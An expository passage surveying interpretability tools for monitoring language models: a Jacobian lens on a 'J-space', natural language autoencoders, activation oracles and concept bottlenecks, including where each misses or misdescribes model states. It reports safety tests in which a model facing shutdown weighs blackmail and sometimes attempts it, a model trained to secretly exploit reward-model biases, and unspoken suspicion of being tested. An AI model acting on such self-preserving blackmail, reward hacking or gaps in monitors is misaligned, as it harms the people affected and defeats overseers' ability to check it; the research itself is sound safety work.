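The model seems to use particular attention heads to pass J-space contents along for reporting. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and asked what it noticed. When they added the vector for "lightning" while the model was reading the question, it reported lightning. They then disabled the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that best relayed word vectors between positions, and the rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%. In ordinary text, this changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they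 disabled random heads.

### Tense and part of speech

A model can apply a grammatical rule correctly while the name of the rule is not in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues showed this by giving a model the same passage after one of two instructions, either to predict the next word or to name a property of the text. They applied the lens at every token of the passage and counted the positions where the property's name ranked in the top ten.

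In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When asked for that word, the model answered "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. When asked what part of speech would come next, it answered "adjective", and related words appeared in the lens at three positions in the passage. Similarly, the word "past" never appeared when the model had to continue a passage in the past tense, but it did when the model was asked when the events took place. Four more examples, covering dialect, register, tone and grammatical number, followed the same pattern.

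The text was identical in each pair, so the difference must come from the question. The model evidently used the property both times, since its predicted words always fitted. Six examples are too few to show how often this happens, but a larger experiment with 24 texts for each of four properties supports the finding. Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for tense and removed its J-space component. Real past-tense sentences raised the probe's reading by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. When the researchers told the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, "past" rose in the lens by several standard deviations and the probe's reading barely changed.

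A monitor that uses the lens as its sensor can therefore miss the tense of a passage when the model is asked one question and detect it when the model is asked another. The model may still be relying on a property when the word for it is missing from the lens. Asking the model about a property can also bring the word into the J-space, so an auditor's question may change the state the auditor wants to inspect.

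Character counts gave a similar result. A model that continues text with a fixed line width has to track each line's length. When it only continued such a passage, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the vectors of numbers in the forties with those of numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. When asked for only the first letter of the count, it answered "F", and the swap changed this to "S". The pattern held across 11 passages.

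A word can also appear in the lens without affecting the model's output. While the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" made the model say that the passage was in French, and name Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage after the same swap, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. A monitor could therefore use the lens to identify the passage's language, but couldn't tell from that reading alone whether the model's next word depended on "Spanish" being there.

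### Reporting an answer without reporting the method

A model can put some of its internal states into words when asked, such as tense and character counts. The way it performs a calculation may be harder to report. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier Anthropic work in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with the method it used. They suspect that the J-space has a similar limit but say the evidence is still thin.

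One of the examples in Gurnee and colleagues' paper fits this suspicion. For the problem $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, in the order the model needed them. It also showed "doubled", and swapping that for "tripled" changed the answer to 70. The 21 appeared already computed, and swapping the vectors for 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to have happened outside the J-space, which received only the result. If asked for its intermediate values, the model could give 21 and 42, but it might describe a plausible textbook method instead of the one it used.

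### What works with the J-space suppressed

The researchers also suppressed the J-space during ordinary tasks. At each token, across a band of layers, they found the ten most active word vectors and removed the activation's projection onto each. They spared any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that they wouldn't simply block its answer. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes this as "deleting the J-space entirely", which is too strong because ten vectors is fewer than half of those typically active and the spared words could still carry information.

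Even so, the effects varied widely across 14 tasks. With the widest band of layers suppressed, the model did about as well as before at classifying sentiment, judging whether sentences were grammatical, finding answers in a passage, picking the odd one out and answering multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. On translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets, simple ciphers and trivia, it did worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 with nothing suppressed.

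The model's performance on maths word problems fell much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written text stored intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have had to hold. If they are right, the lens is most useful where a chain of thought is short or missing.

The researchers describe the surviving tasks as automatic and the others as flexible, but they can't predict which group a new task will fall into. Trivia questions need only one fact, yet performance on them collapsed. Until someone can predict which tasks use the J-space, a developer can't assume that a dangerous task will. The researchers warn that training could reinforce a harmful behaviour until it runs without the J-space, as line breaking does.

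### Reading unspoken suspicion

The lens can still reveal what a transcript leaves out. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", along with "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the vectors for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7%. It wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%.

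When the researchers changed the model's suspicion that it was being tested, its behaviour changed too, which is good evidence that the suspicion affected behaviour. The model still declined in more than nine runs out of ten, often on ethical grounds, so the suspicion was only part of the reason for its good conduct.

The lens also detected a hidden goal on prompts unrelated to it. The researchers used a model that other Anthropic staff had trained to exploit the biases of the systems that score its answers, and to conceal that it does so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even when someone asked the model for 17 times 23, and never appeared in a comparison model. But the researchers knew the model's goal, so they knew which two words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have to notice the two words among ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "chat".

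### Limits of the lens

When a word is missing from the lens's output, the cause may lie in the model or in the lens. The grammar experiment separates the two unusually well, because the lens could detect "past" and "adjective" in the same model, on the same passages, once the question called for them. An inability to detect those words therefore can't explain why they were missing before.

Other failures are harder to interpret. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" and similar pairs in questions about capitals, languages and so on. The swaps redirected the answer in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in directions that don't match the lens's number vectors.

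The lens approximates the later layers by a first-order average, so it can miss information that matters only in combination. For example, a model might output "match" when the two bits that a linear probe couldn't compare, $a$ and $b$, are equal. Its score for that word could be the product $ab$. A small change in $a$ then changes the score in proportion to $b$, which is positive in half of all contexts and negative in the other half, so the average effect is zero. The same is true of a small change in $b$. The lens would read nothing from either bit, although together they determine the model's output.

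In roughly the first third of the network, the lens gives mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers hold nothing reportable or the lens fails that far from the output. They did find that something changes in the model at about the depth where the lens's output becomes readable. They gave the model blends of two country names and measured the activations without the lens. Early activations reflected the proportions of the blend, while those from about 38% of the way through settled on one country or the other. This makes it less likely that the boundary is purely an artefact of the lens, but it doesn't show that the earlier layers hold nothing the model could report.

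The lens also returns an unordered set of concepts. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" may all be present, but the set doesn't show how they are related. An auditor may therefore be unable to tell a model that suspects fraud from one that plans it.

### Concepts longer than one token

Each word vector belongs to a single token, so the lens shows "blackmail" only as the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues tried two remedies. Their template lens covers a fixed list of about 12,700 words. For each word $w$, Claude wrote short passages that ended just before $w$ would naturally come, and the researchers averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages. If $\mu_w$ is this average, $\mu$ the average over all words and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations, the word's vector is

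$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The template lens read "blackmail" as a whole word. Swapping its vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer to a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". Its accuracy stayed about the same for concepts of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens did much worse on the longer ones. But each word takes a few hundred runs of the model, and the template lens sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

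The second remedy, the oracle lens, trains one model to propose short phrases and another to turn phrases into vectors. In the blackmail test, it produced "expose his affair and" at an innocuous word in an email. It explained an average of 31% of the variance, after a rescaling that evens out the directions. It resembles the tools that describe activations in full sentences, but it reconstructs activations only from a weighted sum of phrase vectors. The researchers expect this restriction to reduce invented content.

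*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, August 2026) proposed a method called Concept Lens, which needs less compute. It takes fragments such as "black" from an existing lens and asks the model to complete them, given the original prompt, which might produce "black hole" and "black coffee". The method then puts each candidate into a fixed text that tells the model to remember the concept and continues with a sentence about Paris. It subtracts the usual background from the activations during that sentence to get a vector for the candidate. It then ranks the candidates by how closely their vectors match the original activation.

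Gong and colleagues tested this on five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using 2,400 prompts that each implied a concept without naming it. When the Jacobian lens supplied the fragments, the right concept reached the top ten at some middle layer for 36.6% of prompts. The figure was 54.5% with the R-lens, another single-token lens, and 21.7% for the template lens. Swapping the concept vectors also pushed the models' answers in the expected direction. The tests show that outside researchers can use the Jacobian lens on models other than Claude, and Anthropic's published code makes this easier. Gong and colleagues did not repeat the grammar or suppression experiments.

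Most of the misses came from the search for candidates. When Gong and colleagues added the right concept to the list themselves, it reached the top ten for 80.2% to 98.8% of prompts, depending on the model. With the complete method, it did so for 23.1% to 61.9%. So these models often held a recognisable trace of a concept that the search had not included among the candidates. People already have words for all the test concepts, so a high score is not evidence about concepts that no candidate phrase describes.

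## Can a second model translate activations into reliable descriptions?

The Jacobian lens returns a set of words without showing how they are related. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses copies of a model to describe that model's activations in sentences, so it could in principle distinguish a model that suspects fraud from one that plans it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026. The copies write fluently whether or not their descriptions are true, so researchers need some way to check them.

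### Training the pair

An NLA reads one activation at a time, from a single layer. In the NLAs for Claude models, that layer is usually about two-thirds of the way through the network. An NLA has two halves, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer is a full copy of the target model with a fixed prompt to describe a vector. The activation takes the place of one word's vector in the prompt, and the verbalizer writes four or five short snippets of text. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description but not the activation, and a final linear step turns its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original vector.

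A verbalizer that has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word writes nonsense, so the researchers began with a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of about 0.3 to 0.4. The verbalizer therefore first learns to describe activations by imitating another model's guesses, which were based only on the text.

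Next, the researchers train both halves together. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of an activation $h$, and the reconstructor turns each description $z$ into a vector $R(z)$. Leaving out some adjustments, the reward for a description is

$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2,$$

where both vectors have length 1. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions with high rewards more likely, while the reconstructor learns to predict $h$ from whatever the verbalizer writes. This is how the NLAs for Claude models reached their FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, this stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

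The reward doesn't require a description to be readable or true. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty when the verbalizer moves too far from its warm-start style. They also checked for a private code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, which is good evidence that information passes between the two halves mainly through the ordinary meaning of the words, though the descriptions can still be false.

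### A false sentence with a perfect score

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for Korean royal history and one for formal style. The model has just read a formal passage about the Joseon dynasty that names no king, and the activation is $h = (0.8, 0.6)$. The verbalizer writes, "A formal text that mentions King Jungjong." Descriptions that mentioned Jungjong in the reconstructor's training data nearly always came from formal passages about Joseon, so the reconstructor returns $(0.8, 0.6)$. The reconstruction error is 0 even though the passage doesn't mention Jungjong.

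A true sentence can score worse. If the verbalizer writes only "a formal text", the reconstructor might return $(0, 1)$, which has a squared error of $0.8^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.8$. "A formal text about the Joseon dynasty" would be true and could also score 0, but the reward does not favor it over the sentence about Jungjong.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstruction tests only whether a description identifies the right activation. In their example, a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about the words. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would barely change the reconstruction score. Changing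 the activation and observing what the model does could distinguish these explanations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran some tests of this kind. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a man who grabs a carrot, and the NLA's description at the line break suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit-related words in the description to mouse-related ones, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The model then ended the line on "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

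In another test, a system prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model gave even numbers when the user asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. This is stronger evidence, because the edit didn't mention odd numbers. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words pick out something that affects the choice, but point out that it could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, since all three could respond to the edit in the same way.

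Another experiment shows that reconstruction depends little on plausible claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports that Michael Zhang and Alex Turner warm-started one NLA on implausible descriptions and compared it with a normal one. After training, the two had almost the same FVE, 0.68 and 0.70. A language model judged 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the normal NLA's, which was down from 21% before training.

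### How often the descriptions are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call false claims in NLA descriptions "confabulations". They had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into claims and check each against the text the model had read. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific names or quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text's subject. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, one description named a Korean chronicle that the text didn't mention.

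A description can be wrong about the text but still reflect what is in the activation. A model reading about Joseon might represent Jungjong by association even if the text never mentions him, much as the lens showed animals that the model hadn't reached yet. Checking a description against the text can't distinguish this kind of error from pure invention.

Claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Removing a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one, but this difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. False claims related to the text helped reconstruction more than unrelated false ones, as one would expect from the Jungjong example. The researchers recommend looking for recurring themes in the descriptions and treating individual claims with scepticism.

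Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Their automated judge rated 76% to 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions as contradicted or unsupported by the source text. In one case, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was correct that the text concerned someone's real name, but it gave the names Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell. These rates may overstate the problem, because the judge could count a correct claim about what the model was going to write next as unsupported.

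Although unreliable, the same descriptions still contained a lot of information about the text. A judge that saw only a description could pick the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

Two studies disagree on whether more training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly constant during training. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and found that false or unsupported claims became more common as the FVE rose. The two groups used different models and judges, which may explain the disagreement. Neither found that better reconstruction made the claims more accurate.

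### Telling a true account from a near miss

A person using an NLA to monitor a model needs to know which of several plausible accounts is true. Denamganaï tested this in a draft dated October 2026, using one released NLA for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. The test used the reconstructor to turn each candidate account into a vector, then selected the account whose vector was closest to the real activation. These conditions favour the NLA because the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer, and because the test compares these vectors with the activation itself, which a human reader couldn't do.

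One test compared the NLA's description of an activation with descriptions of activations from other conversations. Across 40 conversations with eight alternatives each, the right description won all 320 comparisons. The other test compared the description with copies that each had one claim changed. The original won only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

The second result, from 35 conversations, is about 1.5 standard errors above chance, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. Its 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, which is consistent with either no ability to discriminate or a moderate one. Swapping a word mechanically, without checking that the meaning changed, gave results between 48.0% and 50.9%. Together, these results suggest there may be a weak response to meaning, but the sample is too small to be confident.

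Denamganaï's measurements of the vectors help explain the near-tie. In one example, the original description was about trademark compliance, and the rival changed "trademark" to "copyright", a difference that matters legally. On average, changing one claim moved the reconstruction only 0.06 degrees further from the true activation. A light paraphrase that kept every claim moved it 1.78 degrees further, and a description of a different activation moved it about 24 degrees. The reconstruction was already off by 22 degrees, so changing one claim added very little to the error.

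The 60.2% figure also depends on the assumption that the NLA's original description is true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the claims from Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, apparently the same one, were contradicted or unsupported. If the original claim is false, the reconstructor may be choosing between two false claims. Suppose 80% of the original claims were false. A perfect judge of truth would pick the original in the 20% of comparisons where it was true and in about half of the rest, for a total of 60%. The test may therefore understate how well the reconstructor recognises true claims, but only if most of the original claims were not true, in which case the NLA would still be unreliable.

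The test also covered only claims that a monitor could check by reading the conversation, such as whether the user asked about trademarks. Denamganaï didn't test how well such a monitor would do. The test also didn't cover claims about what a model plans or intends, which are the ones that would justify using an NLA. The NLA might do better on those claims if the activation represents a plan more distinctly than a detail of the text.

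### Rewarding more than the average

Lek and colleagues developed Flow-NLA to address a different limit of the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that narrows it to east or west has halved the possibilities. But the reconstructor has to return a single vector, and the average of east and west is zero, just like the average of all four directions. If $\mu$ is the average of the activations compatible with a description, the lowest expected squared error is

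$$2 - 2\lVert \mu \rVert.$$

This is 2 with or without the description, so the verbalizer gets no credit for ruling out north and south.

In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. Suppose the activation points east and the noise has pushed it towards the north-east. Without a description, the reconstructor would give a direction between north and east. With a description that rules out north, it can give east. The reward adds up how well the reconstructor removes noise at many noise levels, so it depends on the whole range of activations that fit a description, not only on their average.

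Lek and colleagues compared Flow-NLA with their own reruns of Anthropic's method and with the NLAs Anthropic released. The table gives the share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.

| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Rerun of Anthropic's method | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | none released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

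Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful for answering questions as those from the reruns, and they were better written. This is an improvement, but most of the claims still fail the check. A false statement can also still earn credit under the new reward if it helps to recover the activation by narrowing down the possibilities. Lek and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that differences in how they ran the methods make it harder to attribute the whole gain to the new reward. Denamganaï suggests a more direct remedy, training the NLA to prefer true accounts to altered ones, but this would require accounts already known to be true.

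### Finding what a conversation doesn't contain

NLAs are useful to a monitor only if they do more than summarise the text a model has read. Researchers can test this by planting a secret in a model and checking whether an NLA reveals it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had read about a fictitious Oxford study of 52 biases in the systems that score AI answers. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to discover that the model knew about the biases and was exploiting them.

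Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data, something the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent prompted the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found an NLA description that linked the choice to known biases in scoring systems. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea behind them. An NLA applied to a layer just before the model's midpoint revealed the idea, but one applied two-thirds of the way through did not. When agents could search only the early training documents, which included the fictitious study, they did well without an NLA and gained nothing from adding one.

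This result doesn't show that the NLA got the secret from the activations, because the researchers had initialised the NLA from the altered model and its weights already contained knowledge of the fictitious study. Denamganaï writes that Li and colleagues found that descriptions from verbalizing tools often reflect the tool's own knowledge instead of the target model's. The source may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the secret, but it is crucial for a claim about what a model was representing at a particular moment.

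Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues avoided this problem in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). They used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, and NLAs trained only on the original models. They subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's on the same text and had the verbalizer describe the difference. The verbalizer named the secret word for most of the models, and the most informative positions came before the user's prompt. The text up to those positions didn't contain the word, and the NLAs hadn't been trained on the fine-tuned models, so the word probably came from the activations.

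The same NLAs could also describe combinations of activations. In analogies such as king − man + woman, a single description named the expected fourth word 80% to 87% of the time when the researchers used activations at the words themselves. It rarely mentioned the subtracted word. NLAs did less well at detecting broader misalignment from fine-tuning, where they beat a method that used only the model's outputs but not the best existing methods. Blasi Núñez and colleagues provide good evidence that verbalizers can read activations, but finding one planted word is easier than describing a plan correctly.

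### Suspicions that nobody can check

NLAs detected suspicion of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6, but nobody had planted that suspicion, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no known answer to compare with the descriptions. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing suspicion if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed suspicion in 10 of 16 kinds of test. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced any suspicion. Among 50 ordinary coding transcripts, the NLA flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. Pushing the model's activations towards or away from a direction linked to testing also raised or lowered the measure, as expected.

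Šekrst and Geld object that these checks show only that something in the model differs between tests and ordinary use. The difference could be a belief about being tested, or a response to artificial prompts or benchmark formatting. Hidden objectives and deliberate deception in a deployed model likewise have no planted answer to check against, so NLA findings are hardest to confirm by other means in the most important cases.

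In the blackmail scenario, the only test in which the model often stated its suspicion openly, the NLA detected suspicion less often than a reader of the text would. One reason is that an NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so the researchers sampled only 50 activations from responses thousands of tokens long. But the descriptions also failed to mention suspicion at tokens right next to the model's statement of it. The absence of suspicion from an NLA's descriptions is therefore not strong evidence that a model suspects nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare tests rather than to estimate how strongly a model believes anything.

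### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about activations instead of describing them unprompted. Karvonen and colleagues named the method in *Activation Oracles* (2025). The oracle is a copy of the target model with additional trained weights, and it receives one or more activations along with a question such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know. For example, they might tell an assistant to discuss paradoxes in quantum mechanics, withhold that instruction from the oracle, and train the oracle to infer it from later activations.

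A direct question is useful when an auditor knows what to look for, but it can also suggest the answer. An oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian can guess plausibly without reading much from the activation. An NLA description that mentions Russian unprompted is better evidence. NLA descriptions did this when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in other languages, and they led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

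The same researchers also trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by about 10%. When asked about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. They note that they used a minimal training method, which probably made both problems worse.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle's answers also don't show how likely they are to be right. An oracle can fail even when the activation contains the relevant concept, so *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) treats the ability to put a concept into words as separate from the concept's presence in the activation. Researchers can reduce some sources of error. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is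 in "evaluation or deployment", then asks again with the two words reversed and averages the results, in case the oracle favours the option it read last. This corrects for word order but not for what the question itself suggests to the oracle.

Methods that don't read activations sometimes work as well or better. In an informal test in *Activation Oracles*, a model described the film *Her* and got three of 14 details wrong. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, two of them actual errors, but asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well. AuditBench, a larger comparison that Denamganaï cites, tested auditing tools on 56 models with planted behaviours. The best methods that used only the models' outputs beat those that read activations, including oracles.

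## What if a model uses concepts for which people have no words?

The Jacobian lens, NLAs and activation oracles all describe activations in existing words. If a model's behaviour depended on a concept that people had never named, these tools might return the nearest familiar concept or miss the unnamed one altogether. Most interpretability research looks for concepts that people readily understand, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes other concepts as underexplored.

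Ayonrinde and Jaburi set out the problem with two sets. $C_M$ contains the concepts available to a machine, and $C_H$ those available to a human interpreter. People may be able to learn some of the machine concepts they lack, given effort or a good explanation. Alien concepts, $C_A$, are the ones that nobody can effectively translate into human terms:

$$C_A \subset C_M \setminus C_H.$$

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that generally intelligent neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. They think interpretability research needs some version of this to be true, but they offer no argument that it is.

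The strong version of the conjecture is that people can understand everything important to such a system's behaviour if they have enough time, concise explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak version claims this only for most of the behaviour. With enough time and paper, a person could work through a network's arithmetic by hand and reproduce its answers without understanding them, so the strong version needs to specify which aids count. The weak version needs a measure of "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention variance explained as one option, but a model could then satisfy the weak version even if an alien concept that accounted for 1% of the variance determined when the model refuses requests.

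### Missing words and missing concepts

People often have a concept without having a word for it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Russian, which has separate words for lighter and darker blue where English has one. English speakers can still see the difference and describe it in a phrase. Other concepts take many examples to learn, and a concept is alien only if people cannot be taught it either.

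*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests testing whether someone has learned a machine concept by having them predict how the machine would classify new examples. Success is good evidence that people can learn the concept, or at least a close substitute. Failure is much weaker evidence that they can't, because the teaching may have been poor. It is therefore hard to see how researchers could show that people cannot learn a particular concept.

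Pierucci and colleagues use a counting argument to argue that models could have concepts that people cannot describe. A property of internal states is a set of states, so a system with $N$ possible states has $2^N$ properties. The three-bit system from earlier has 8 states and 256 properties. If activations could take infinitely many values, there would be more properties than finite descriptions. In a real network they can't, but most properties would still take far too long to write down.

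However, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge, nearly all of these properties are arbitrary collections of states that no network uses. Any distinction a network does compute has a finite description, namely the weights and operations that compute it. People may be unable to understand that description, but the counting argument gives no reason to expect that they will be.

Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers using probes and SAEs would mostly find human concepts even in a model full of alien ones. Probes find only what someone chose to look for, and researchers tend to judge an SAE's features by whether anyone can label them. The paper proposes looking instead for internal structures that recur across prompts and change the output when researchers alter them, but for which every proposed description is weak or unstable.

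### Forcing predictions through human concepts

Instead of interpreting a network afterwards, a developer can force its predictions through a vocabulary chosen in advance. A concept bottleneck model scores each input on a list of human concepts and then predicts the answer from those scores. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, use a simple version for yes-or-no tasks:

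$$\hat c = Qa, \qquad p = \sigma(w \cdot \hat c + b)$$

Here $a$ is an activation from an existing network, each row of $Q$ acts as a linear probe for one concept, and $\sigma$ turns the weighted total into a probability. Training penalises errors in both the concepts and the final answer. For example, a model that tells gulls from terns might use the concepts "white upperparts" and "gull-like shape". A user can see how much each concept contributed to the answer, and can change a concept's score to see how the answer changes.

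The scores can carry more information than their labels describe. Suppose every bird in a set of photographs has white upperparts, and the model scores this concept 0.9 for gulls and 0.8 for terns. If a score above 0.5 means "yes", the model is right about the upperparts every time. But a cutoff of 0.85 also separates every gull from every tern. A model that used this cutoff would seem to recognise gulls by their white upperparts, even though terns have them too.

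Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model classifies someone as male by encoding the name of a basketball team in the score for "young". Leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so it is easy to overlook. One check is to give the model only concepts that should be irrelevant and see whether it can still predict the answer.

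Leakage is possible because training rewards a score for containing its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a response called a hard bottleneck, which rounds each score to 1 (yes) or 0 (no) before the model uses it. In the bird example, both scores become 1 and the model can no longer tell gulls from terns. Rounding stops the leak but loses accuracy, because the vocabulary lacks a concept that the task needs.

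Some concept-based models keep their accuracy by letting unlabelled information bypass the concepts. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), making these models rely on the concepts alone can substantially worsen their predictions. Much of their accuracy may therefore come from the unlabelled information.

A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs as the extra information that the predicted concepts gave about the answer, compared with the true concepts. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 and a probabilistic version scored 0.108. ECBM scored only 0.002, because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. These figures come from one training run per design. Leakage measures are also still immature. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen,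 Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested its measure mainly on artificial data and found that the measure's stability depended on the classifier used to compute it.

### How complete is a vocabulary?

Yeh and colleagues proposed a way to measure how much of a network's decision a set of concepts can account for, in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They replace an activation with its concept scores, train a small network to rebuild a usable activation from them, and run the rest of the original model on the result. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) writes the main part of the score as

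$$\sup_g \Pr\Bigl[\,y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}\bigl(g(c(x))\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $c(x)$ gives the concept scores for an input $x$, $g$ is the small network, $h$ is the rest of the original model and $y$ is the correct answer. The expression is the best accuracy that any $g$ can achieve. The completeness score rescales this accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and the original model scores 1. If guessing is right 50% of the time, the original model 95% and the concepts alone 77%, the completeness is $27/45 = 0.6$.

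Completeness is a property of a set of concepts as a whole. For example, when the answer depends on whether two bits are equal, neither bit alone helps predict it, but the two together are complete because they determine it.

*GCExplainer* (2021), which extracted concepts from networks that classify the nodes of a graph, gives an example of an incomplete vocabulary. On one dataset the network was 99% accurate, but the concepts had a completeness of only 0.678, because most described the common background structure rather than the rarer structures attached to it. SAEs also capture rare features poorly.

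A high score doesn't prove that the vocabulary is good either, because $g$ can use any information that has leaked into the concept scores. In the bird example, "white upperparts" would count as complete for telling gulls from terns. Researchers can avoid this by using the true yes-or-no labels instead of the model's scores. The measure would still be an average, so, like the FVE, it could hide a gap that matters only in rare cases.

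### Contradictions among known concepts

People can sometimes tell that they are missing a concept because the ones they have contradict each other. Parisini and colleagues illustrate this with a navigator who believes the Earth is flat and tracks the distances to the North and South Poles. The navigator expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But on a round Earth, going below the surface can shorten both, which makes no sense without the concept of depth. Parisini and colleagues call such a contradiction "concept frustration", after frustration in physics, where the pairwise couplings between magnetic spins cannot all be satisfied at once.

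Their test compares two known concepts, $r$ and $l$, with an unnamed direction $j$ that an SAE found in the same activations. Let $Z_{rl}$ be the similarity between the known concepts, and $S_{rj}$ and $S_{lj}$ their similarities to the unnamed direction, all between $-1$ and $1$. The three are frustrated when

$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{rl}) \neq \operatorname{sign}(S_{rj}\,S_{lj}).$$

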